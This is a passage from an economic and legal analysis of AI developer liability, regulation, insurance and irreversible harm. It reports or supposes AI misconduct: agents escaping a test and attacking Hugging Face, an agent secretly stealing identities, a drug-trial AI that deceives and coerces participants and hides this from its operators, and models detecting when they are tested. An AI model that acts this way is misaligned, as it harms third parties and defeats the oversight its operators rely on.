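which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. At the best x, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

The company's own costs are different. Victims sue with probability q, and the company can't pay more than its assets, y. If it considers only its own money, it minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. It therefore takes only as much care as society would want if an accident did q × min(h, y) of harm.

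Suppose that spending $20 million on care would reduce the chance of a $2 billion accident by five percentage points. The developer has $500 million, and there is a 50% chance that victims would sue. The expected savings are

- for society, 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million
- for the developer, 0.05 × 0.5 × $500 million = $12.5 million.

Society would gain five times what the care costs, but the developer would lose $7.5 million by paying for it, so it skips the care.

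Neither weakness alone would cause this. If victims always sued, the care would save the developer $25 million. If they sued half the time but the developer could pay the full $2 billion, the care would save it $50 million. Larger harms don't change how much a judgment-proof developer saves by taking care. If the accident would do $20 billion of harm, the care would save society $1 billion but would still save the developer only $12.5 million.

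The largest AI companies can pay for much more than that, but not for the worst disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for Katrina eight times over but for only about 6% of the pandemic. It might not be able to pay even that, because much of a company's value comes from the profits investors expect, which could vanish after a disaster.

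### When regulation does better

In Shavell's model, regulators don't know how much harm each company could do, so they set one standard for all companies, suited to the average harm. Companies that could do less harm than average then spend too much on care, and companies that could do more spend too little.

Regulation is better than liability if companies are unlikely to be sued, have few assets or all pose similar risks. If every company always had to pay in full for the harm it caused, liability alone would give the best result. In cases between these, it is usually best to use both. The threat of liability makes riskier companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, which saves safer companies money.

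In Shavell's example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better choice if using only one | Best standard if using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

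In the bottom row, where the threat of liability is weakest, no company does more than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation has no effect.

A safety case could reduce the regulator's information disadvantage, because each developer has to explain the risks of its own system. The regulator could then ask for more care from developers of riskier systems. But it would rely on information from the developer, which has a reason to understate the risk.

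The four considerations that Shavell lists for choosing between liability and regulation don't all favour the same answer for frontier AI.

| Consideration | Liability does better if | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the regulator | Developers know more about their models, but governments may know more about potential attackers |
| Ability to pay | The company can afford the damages | Large developers can pay for most accidents, but not for the worst catastrophes |
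| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who harmed them | This is easy if an agent deletes a customer's files, but hard if a criminal secretly used AI |
| Administrative cost | Checking everyone would be expensive and few accidents would reach court | There are few frontier models, so reviewing all of them is affordable |

Shavell also considers a danger that only the regulator knows about. If companies underestimate it, they take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm. For example, a government could have secret intelligence about a terrorist group, and it might be able to set a stricter standard without revealing what it knows.

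### Galle and Logue on acting beforehand

Many legal scholars prefer to act after harm because the government knows more by then. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (Galle, 2015) argues that these scholars underrate the alternatives, such as taxing a risky activity in advance. A single tax rate would be too high for safe companies and too low for dangerous ones, but the government could sort companies into groups and tax each at a different rate. Logue's reply, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, reports that using three rates instead of one cut the loss from wrong rates by three-quarters in Galle's simulation.

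Logue accepts Galle's point about companies that can't pay. Suppose each unit of a product has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per unit. A company with only $2 million expects to pay $20 per unit, so it would not add a $75 safety device even if the device removed the danger. A $100 tax on each dangerous unit would make the device worth buying, and a rule could require it.

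Galle also argues that managers may ignore the risk of a lawsuit if they expect to leave the company before anyone sues, and that companies may persuade politicians to cancel a penalty when it falls due. Logue agrees that managers' short time horizons are a serious problem, but thinks compulsory insurance could help because the company would pay premiums now. A permanent scheme could prevent political interference by paying victims automatically, as American schemes already do for workplace and vaccine injuries. Politicians would not have to vote on each payment, and the people who benefited would have a reason to defend the scheme.

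Taxing companies at different rates according to their risk can be worse than using a single rate if dangerous companies manage to pass as safe. This would be a serious problem for AI. If estimates of a model's risk can be wrong by a factor of ten, a tax based on them can be too. Logue concludes that after-the-fact remedies work best for large, well-informed companies that can pay for most of the harm they might do, and that combining these remedies with upfront requirements is often better than using either alone.

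### Negligence or strict liability?

American developers can already face negligence claims. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose model writes a computer worm during a test. If the worm escaped and damaged millions of machines, the company could be liable for failing to contain it. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. To win a negligence case, though, the victims would have to show that the developer took too little care.

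In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) thinks courts would define care too narrowly. He compares an AI developer with an SUV driver who hits a pedestrian. A court would ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, it would probably ask whether a developer used established safety methods, but not whether the developer should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider that question itself, because it would pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

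Courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger (Weil, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*). But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to these activities, so legislatures may have to act. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill for cases in which an AI agent does something that would be wrongful if a person did it. Suppose a user asks an agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

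Other proposals would change the law less. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but add a rule from product cases that sometimes lets a victim win by showing that a product malfunctioned, without identifying the exact fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, favours a form of strict liability but warns that treating every harm from an AI system as a malfunction could penalise safety measures.

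Strict liability can also stop releases that would benefit society. Suppose a carefully tested model would bring $150 million in benefits and do $100 million of harm, but the developer would earn only $80 million from it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the model off the market and society would miss a net gain of $50 million. Under negligence, the developer could release the model without paying for the harm, provided a court agreed that it had been careful. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than excuse developers from paying for the harm.

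In Shavell's terms, strict liability makes a developer more likely to have to pay, but it doesn't raise the limit on how much the developer can pay. The model bill applies to catastrophes, where that limit matters most.

### Charging for catastrophes that nearly happened

If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, a court could charge it for the risk before one happens. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court should add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' actual losses.

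In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

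so each participant receives another $20 million.

However, the developer would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if a near miss were certain to happen and reach court. If the chance were one in ten, it would expect to pay $200 million. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference, which many developers could not pay. Weil accepts that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely.

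American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the victims' losses, but the punitive damages in this example are 200 times the losses. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and if the true figure were 0.02%, the award would be ten times too high. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury would know more because it would have seen how the system failed.

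Charging more for small accidents may also fail to encourage the right research. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and might also carry a risk of extreme harm. If companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents, they are less likely to give the AI too much autonomy, which can benefit society even if they do less research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the best possible result when research makes the AI safer in general, but no liability rule can do so when research targets only the extreme risk. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better in that case.

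Charging developers extra for ordinary accidents might not lead them to reduce catastrophic risks. In an invented example, a developer expects to pay $60 million a year for ordinary accidents, three times the harm they do. Research that halved every kind of risk would save it $30 million. Research on stopping an AI from escaping human control could be worth much more to society, but would save the developer nothing if it prevented no ordinary accidents. Weil recognises that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little to prevent catastrophes, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

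### Making other developers share the cost

Friedman would make other developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. The idea comes from American insurance, where state funds supported by other insurers help a failed company's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. If a developer with $20 billion caused $100 billion of damage, the others would owe the remaining $80 billion, and one with a quarter of their combined risk would pay $20 billion.

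Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools, since a rival's accident could cost them billions. They are also better placed than most regulators to understand one another's methods. But a developer might take less care if it knew its rivals would pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge the rivals only once the responsible company has run out of money. Bankruptcy could cause new problems if the company was about to make a safety breakthrough or if a less careful competitor bought its technology. Another option is to charge the rivals sooner and make the company repay them over time.

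The formula may be a bigger weakness because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how large a developer is. A careful company could pay almost as much as a careless one of the same size. The industry also could not cover every disaster. Ten developers worth $1 trillion each could not together pay for a $16 trillion pandemic.

### Why liability may not be enough

Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability should support regulation and fill gaps until there are adequate rules, but not replace regulation. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source. Someone who loses money to a hacker, for example, may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can also take years or even decades, and most settle without a judgment from which other developers could learn how much care the law requires. Some harms, such as interference in an election, are hard to turn into damages.

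Liability also leaves each developer to act on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers consider releasing similar models, each of which would earn $50 million and cause $100 million of expected harm. Four estimate the harm correctly and hold their models back. The fifth expects only $20 million of harm and goes ahead, so the only model released is the one whose developer misjudged the risk. A regulator can make mistakes too, but an independent review gives someone else a chance to correct the developer's estimate.

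Negligence law can even discourage developers from looking for dangers, because their records could help victims prove that they knew about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or having courts count it in their favour when they do. A compulsory safety case would impose that requirement. Strict liability would also help, because such records would matter less in victims' claims.

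Weil replies that legislatures could settle the liability rules before any disaster, and that insurers could restrain overconfident developers. Weil also argues that liability can work when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to choose a standard before anyone knows who is right, whereas a developer's liability depends on the harm that occurs. This is a substantial advantage for ordinary accidents, from which people soon learn whose estimate was wrong, but it is much less useful for a catastrophe, because the harm has already happened by the time anyone knows who was right.

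### When insurance creates an upfront price

Insurance can make a developer pay for risk before release, through its premium, instead of only in a lawsuit that might come years later. For this to work, the insurer must charge careful developers less, and the policy must cover most of the possible harm. Logue argues that the law also has to require the policy, because a company with $500 million has little reason to buy $2 billion of cover when most of it would go toward damages the company couldn't otherwise pay.

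In the earlier example, $20 million of care would save society $100 million. What it saves the developer depends on the insurance.

| Insurance | Developer's saving from taking care | Does it take care? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.5 million | No |
| $2 billion of cover, with a lower premium for careful developers | $50 million | Yes |
| $2 billion of cover, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |

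The $50 million is the reduction in the insurer's expected payout (0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion). It is still only half of society's saving because victims sue only half the time. Insurance can make up for a developer's lack of assets, but not for lawsuits that are never filed. If the insurer can't tell which developers are careful, insurance makes the problem worse by creating moral hazard, because the developer no longer has even its own $500 million at stake.

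Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can do the most good with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because those people can't punish the company for a dangerous product by taking their business elsewhere. Trout would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not rely on an insurer that it alone owned, since it would be insuring itself. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

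Weil suggests requiring more insurance for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an insurer or raise enough money to insure itself couldn't release the model. The insurer would then act much like a regulator reviewing a safety case. But Logue points out that an insurer's refusal isn't always final. Most American states arrange cover for drivers no insurer will accept, and a government eager for AI progress might do the same for developers.

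### Why insurers are excluding AI

Many insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 American insurers asked in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for AI exclusions.

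CSIS explains that insurers don't know how often AI will cause losses or how large the losses could be. They also can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurers rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but one fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Some specialist insurers do sell AI cover. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer manages its AI, and Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation. But these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

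With $300 million of insurance, taking care in the example would reduce the developer's premium by $7.5 million, if the insurer could verify that care was taken. It would also reduce the damages the developer expects to pay out of its own funds by $12.5 million. These savings add up to the $20 million cost of taking care, so the developer would just break even.

CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, independent inspectors whose findings insurers could use, and preparations for government help with the largest losses. The model for this help is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear power companies and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil opposes copying it for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make every future AI system safe. He wants developers to keep bearing the risk of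 the worst outcomes. Government help would make victims more likely to receive compensation, but it could also give developers less reason to prevent the disaster.

### The California lawsuit and the federal inquiries

A state can sue even when individual victims have too little at stake to sue themselves. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, and argues that this made the company a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has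 strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from them, and repay any money it obtained improperly. California also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, OpenAI's foundation and the company it oversees.

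The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but the public about only 27. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. The court orders and lost profits could therefore matter more than the penalty.

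The suit resembles Weil's near-miss proposal in that California can ask a court to intervene without waiting for a larger harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, so the victims' own losses may be small compared with what a similar attack on a hospital could do. Weil would also make developers pay the expected cost of a catastrophe, but California isn't asking OpenAI to do that.

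Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists claims for negligence, strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The complaint describes harm to particular people, including a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The case could therefore be a more direct test of whether a developer is strictly liable for what its chatbot does.

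The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is still investigating. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). OpenAI promised to cooperate (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). An investigation like this can end without any charges.

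A developer can make legal cases about deception less likely by being more honest or more careful. It can also do so by promising less about safety, which is an unwelcome side effect of such cases.

### Which harms can liability control?

Shavell's model gives a simple way to compare harms. The share of a harm that a developer expects to pay is

q × min(h, y) ÷ h.

The table applies this to a developer with $500 billion and one with $500 million. The chances of a lawsuit are invented, and victims who sue are assumed to recover all their losses. The outage is the size of CrowdStrike's in 2024, and the pandemic costs as much as COVID-19 cost the United States.

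| Harm | Size | Chance of a lawsuit | Share paid by the $500 billion developer | Share paid by the $500 million developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's records | $5 million | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Criminals use AI to steal $100 each from a million people | $100 million | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A faulty AI system causes a worldwide computer outage | $13 billion | 70% | 70% | 2.7% |
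| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | $16 trillion | 50% | 1.6% | 0.0016% |

Liability can control accidents like the deleted records, whatever the developer's size. The developer expects to pay for most of the harm, so it has good reason to buy any assessment that is clearly worth its cost, and a law requiring one would add little. Liability works similarly for the outage if the developer is rich, but a small developer would need much more insurance or a rule requiring it to take care.

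The developer's wealth makes no difference for the thefts, because few victims would sue over $100 and most would not know which AI system the criminals had used. Lawsuits by states or large groups of victims could increase the share of the losses the developer pays if investigators could trace the thefts to its model. If they could not, penalties for poor safeguards would work better, because a regulator could impose them without connecting the developer to each victim.

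Liability works least well for the pandemic, even setting aside whether money can make up for the deaths. Suppose a $30 million assessment would reduce the chance of the pandemic by one in 10,000. It would prevent $1.6 billion of expected harm but save even the $500 billion developer only $25 million in expected damages. A developer that considered only its own liability would skip the assessment, so the government would have to require it to ensure it happened.

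## How does irreversible harm change the calculation?

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for assessing a system before release, but only if the assessment can find the danger. If people can learn about the harm only by using the system, they gain no information by waiting, and releasing it can be the better choice even though the harm would be permanent.

### Three ways a harm can be irreversible

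A developer may be unable to withdraw the system, the harm may continue after withdrawal, or the victims may have lost something that neither money nor repairs can restore. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

| Case | Can the developer withdraw the system? | Does withdrawal stop the harm? | Can anything restore the victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing agent overcharges customers | Yes | Yes | Yes, refunds |
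| A medical assistant recommends a fatal dose | Yes | Yes, for later patients | No |
| Criminals use a company's online model to steal medical records | Yes | No, they keep copies | Only for financial losses |
| Criminals commit fraud with a model whose weights are public | No | Withdrawal is impossible | Mostly, if someone can trace the losses |
| Terrorists use a company's online model to make and release a pathogen | Yes | No, it keeps spreading | Not those who die |

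A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer that can't withdraw a system can do little about any misuse it discovers. Harm can also continue after withdrawal. For example, monitoring can prevent new thefts of records but can't recover those already stolen. Damages can't undo a permanent loss, though the threat of paying them may still make developers careful.

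Reversibility is often a matter of degree. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that people can restore some lost forests at considerable expense, so the question is often how much restoration would cost. Withdrawing an AI system can be technically easy but expensive for its users. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats a company's spending on building AI into its operations as a sunk cost, which the company can't recover if it reverses the decision. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

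### Sunstein's two conceptions

In one sense every loss is irreversible, because nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but few people would pay much to prevent it. Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two more specific things.

One argument for spending more on precautions comes from economics. When people don't yet know how bad a permanent loss would be, it can be worth paying to keep their choices open until they know more. Economists call the gain from doing so option value.

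The second idea comes from ethics. Some losses differ in kind from losing money. A person whose therapy records appear online might accept $50,000 in compensation, but the money doesn't restore their privacy. Sunstein accepts that people trade such things for money all the time, so they aren't infinitely valuable. The idea therefore can't determine how much to spend on a precaution, but it is a reason not to assume that a harm no longer matters once someone has paid for it, and it applies most strongly to deaths.

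American environmental law uses upfront assessment to deal with irreversible harm. Before a federal agency builds a road through an unspoiled area, it has to study the environmental effects, though it doesn't have to choose the least damaging option. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained that a court might stop a project until the study is finished because officials are less willing to abandon a project that is nearly complete. A late study may therefore have no effect. A developer that has already promised a model to customers might be similarly reluctant to act on a late safety case.

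### Where option value comes from

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they can't undo logging once it happens. When they expect to learn more about the forest's value, they should count the loss of the option to preserve it against logging.

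Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average when they compare options. Henry showed that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Option value depends on learning as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker expects to learn something by waiting. However, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour the more flexible choice. *Option Value and Flexibility* points out that Arrow, Fisher and Henry used a special case in which the present and future payoffs add up.

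### A two-period example

As an invented example, suppose an AI system would bring $10 million of benefits in each of two periods, and the assessment costs nothing. There is a 20% chance that the system would also do $40 million of harm in each period.

First suppose that an assessment during the first period would reveal whether the system is harmful. If the developer waits, it releases the system in the second period only if it is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth

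0.8 × $10 million = $8 million.

If the developer releases the system immediately, the expected value of the first period is $10 million − 0.2 × $40 million = $2 million. What happens after that depends on whether withdrawing the system stops the harm.

- If it does, the developer withdraws a harmful system and keeps a harmless one. The second period is worth $8 million, for a total of $10 million.
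- If it doesn't, the harm continues whatever the developer does, so it may as well keep the system in use for the benefits. The second period is then worth $2 million, for a total of $4 million. Withdrawing a harmful system anyway would reduce the total to $2 million.

If real use is the only way to discover the harm, a developer that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth only $2 million.

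| How people find out | Waiting | Releasing now, if withdrawal stops the harm | Releasing now, if the harm continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessment reveals the harm | $8 million | $10 million | At most $4 million |
| Only use reveals the harm | $2 million | $10 million | At most $4 million |

Continuing harm makes waiting the better choice if an assessment can reveal the harm. If only use can reveal it, releasing the system is better whether or not the harm continues.

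The option value of waiting is $6 million, the difference in value between waiting with an assessment and waiting without one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax that would correct a careless calculation. Someone who forgot about the assessment would compare $4 million from releasing the system with $2 million from waiting, and would release it even though its harm can't be stopped. Subtracting $6 million from the value of releasing it would lead them to the right decision, which is to wait.

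Fisher and Hanemann also warn that option value isn't a separate benefit if the rest of the calculation is correct. The earlier break-even inequality already counts the harm that an assessment prevents, so adding option value would count that gain twice. Continuing harm affects the inequality mainly by making H larger. In the example, it raises the expected harm that waiting prevents from $8 million to $16 million, while the benefits lost by waiting rise only from $10 million to $12 million.

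Real assessments miss some dangers. If an assessment found only a share s of harmful systems, waiting would be worth $2 million + s × $6 million. Releasing the system now would be worth $4 million if any harm would continue, so waiting would be better only if the assessment found more than a third of harmful systems. A safety case that found half would make waiting worth $5 million. If only half of safety cases were that thorough and the rest found nothing, waiting would be worth $3.5 million on average, less than releasing the system now.

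Because the example has only two periods, it also understates how severe permanent harm could be. If a better system would replace this one after two periods but the harm would last for ten, releasing this one now would bring $20 million in benefits and do an expected $80 million of harm. If the danger could be discovered only through use, the best choice would be never to release the system. An assessment would be useful only if it found about 90% of harmful systems, because each one it missed would do so much damage.

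### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep using an old technology or switch to a new one, such as AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. As time passes without one, people become more confident that the technology is safe. A sector should start using it when

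gain per year > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back,

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output the sector would have produced with the old technology.

In the main illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. A sector should therefore wait until its yearly gain is at least 0.5% of the total loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would have fallen to about 8% and the required gain to about 0.2%. The least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption would take about 40 years.

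If the technology improved more quickly, adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. This applies only in sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

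Companies would adopt the technology too early because they would bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at a different rate in each sector, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The 40-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. It depends on the assumption that AI starts out no more productive than the technology it replaces, so waiting sacrifices little output in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

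### Gans's case for learning through use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use AI, which Gans calls "lab learning". In his own model, people learn by using AI, and wider use makes them more likely to notice any harm.

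If society can abandon AI after discovering harm, adopting it fully straight away is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where b is the benefit per period, d is the harm per period, μ is the probability of harm and δ is the weight given to the second period. The last term is the value of continuing if AI proves harmless.

This can justify adopting a technology that people expect to do more harm than good at first. Suppose the chance of harm in the earlier example were 30% instead of 20%, and both periods counted equally. The first period would lose $2 million on average, but the second would gain $7 million on average because the developer would withdraw the system if it proved harmful. Releasing the system would therefore be worth $5 million on average, although a developer that couldn't learn from the first period shouldn't release it. Release would remain worthwhile until the chance of harm reached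 40%.

Gans compares each kind of learning with a case where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | If society can reverse adoption | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists should adopt more slowly; some pessimists should adopt faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists should adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

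Gans therefore agrees that permanence is a reason for optimists to be careful. With the original 20% chance of harm, the best choice in his model would be to release the system to about two-thirds of users if nobody could reverse the release. But some pessimists should accept a little permanent harm to find out whether a much larger benefit is safe.

### Which harms can people discover before release?

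Neither model shows which kind of learning is more realistic. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify trying AI in a few sectors.

The disagreement is older than modern AI. Fisher and Hanemann wrote that whether people have to develop a resource to learn about it depends on what they are uncertain about. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought research was the more common way to learn about environmental harm. They also asked how much development would be necessary if research weren't enough, since a few exploratory wells might reveal as much as a whole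 oil field. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* uses genetically modified organisms to show that the usual case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment provides new information.

AI developers can learn about some harms before release by testing, for example, whether a model finds unknown security flaws or gives useful help with a biological weapon. Other harms depend on how millions of people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, reports that Gans considers misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers hard to assess without real use. A laboratory study might find that students write worse essays with a chatbot, but it wouldn't show how schools would change their teaching over the next five years.

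OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a broader view. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI's risks are real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". His approach is reasonable for harms that appear while they are still small. It is much less convincing for an AI-assisted pandemic, because people would learn that the model was dangerous only after the pathogen had begun to spread. Gans is mainly concerned with more familiar harms, such as job losses and misinformation.

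Tests before release are therefore most useful for finding the dangerous abilities behind many of the worst permanent harms. These tests are imperfect, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. When harms appear only in use, a developer may be able to learn enough about them from a limited group of users.

### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an AI deployment that nobody can reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which people used through its servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. People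 were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no reliable way to stop them using or sharing their copies.

The original developer also can't monitor those copies or ban people who misuse them. Users can turn off external filters and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models to remove safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even an accidental fault can last, because the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version.

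Publishing weights also has benefits that a company's online service can't fully match. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hospital can keep sensitive data on its own computers, researchers can study how a model works internally, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can also run and modify the model instead of depending on a few suppliers.

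A developer can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published, so keeping them private has option value. In the two-period example, suppose that using the system through the developer's servers brings $10 million a period and reveals any harm, which the developer could stop by withdrawing the system. The developer could do this for one period, then publish the weights if the system proves harmless. Publishing immediately would be better only if open weights raised the benefits above $15 million a period. The benefits would have to be higher still if people removed the safeguards from the published version and did more harm with it.

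Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models set lower capability thresholds for further evaluation, because they can't rely on controls after release. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes basing a model's openness on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

The harm from publishing also depends on what people can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to that posed by existing technologies, and warns that small increases can accumulate. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10% would together raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

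### Can precautions be irreversible too?

Delaying a useful system also causes permanent losses. A developer can't recover the money it spends on an assessment, and users never get back the months they spent waiting. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that both the costs of a policy and the harm it prevents can be irreversible. Sunstein explains that some economists have used this argument to recommend spending less on cutting greenhouse gas emissions until people know more, because nobody can recover money invested in the wrong equipment.

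Precautions can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. Sunstein gives the example of a court order that closes a logging road to protect a forest. If workers need the road to remove diseased trees, the order could let the infection spread. Holding back a model that finds security flaws carries a similar risk.

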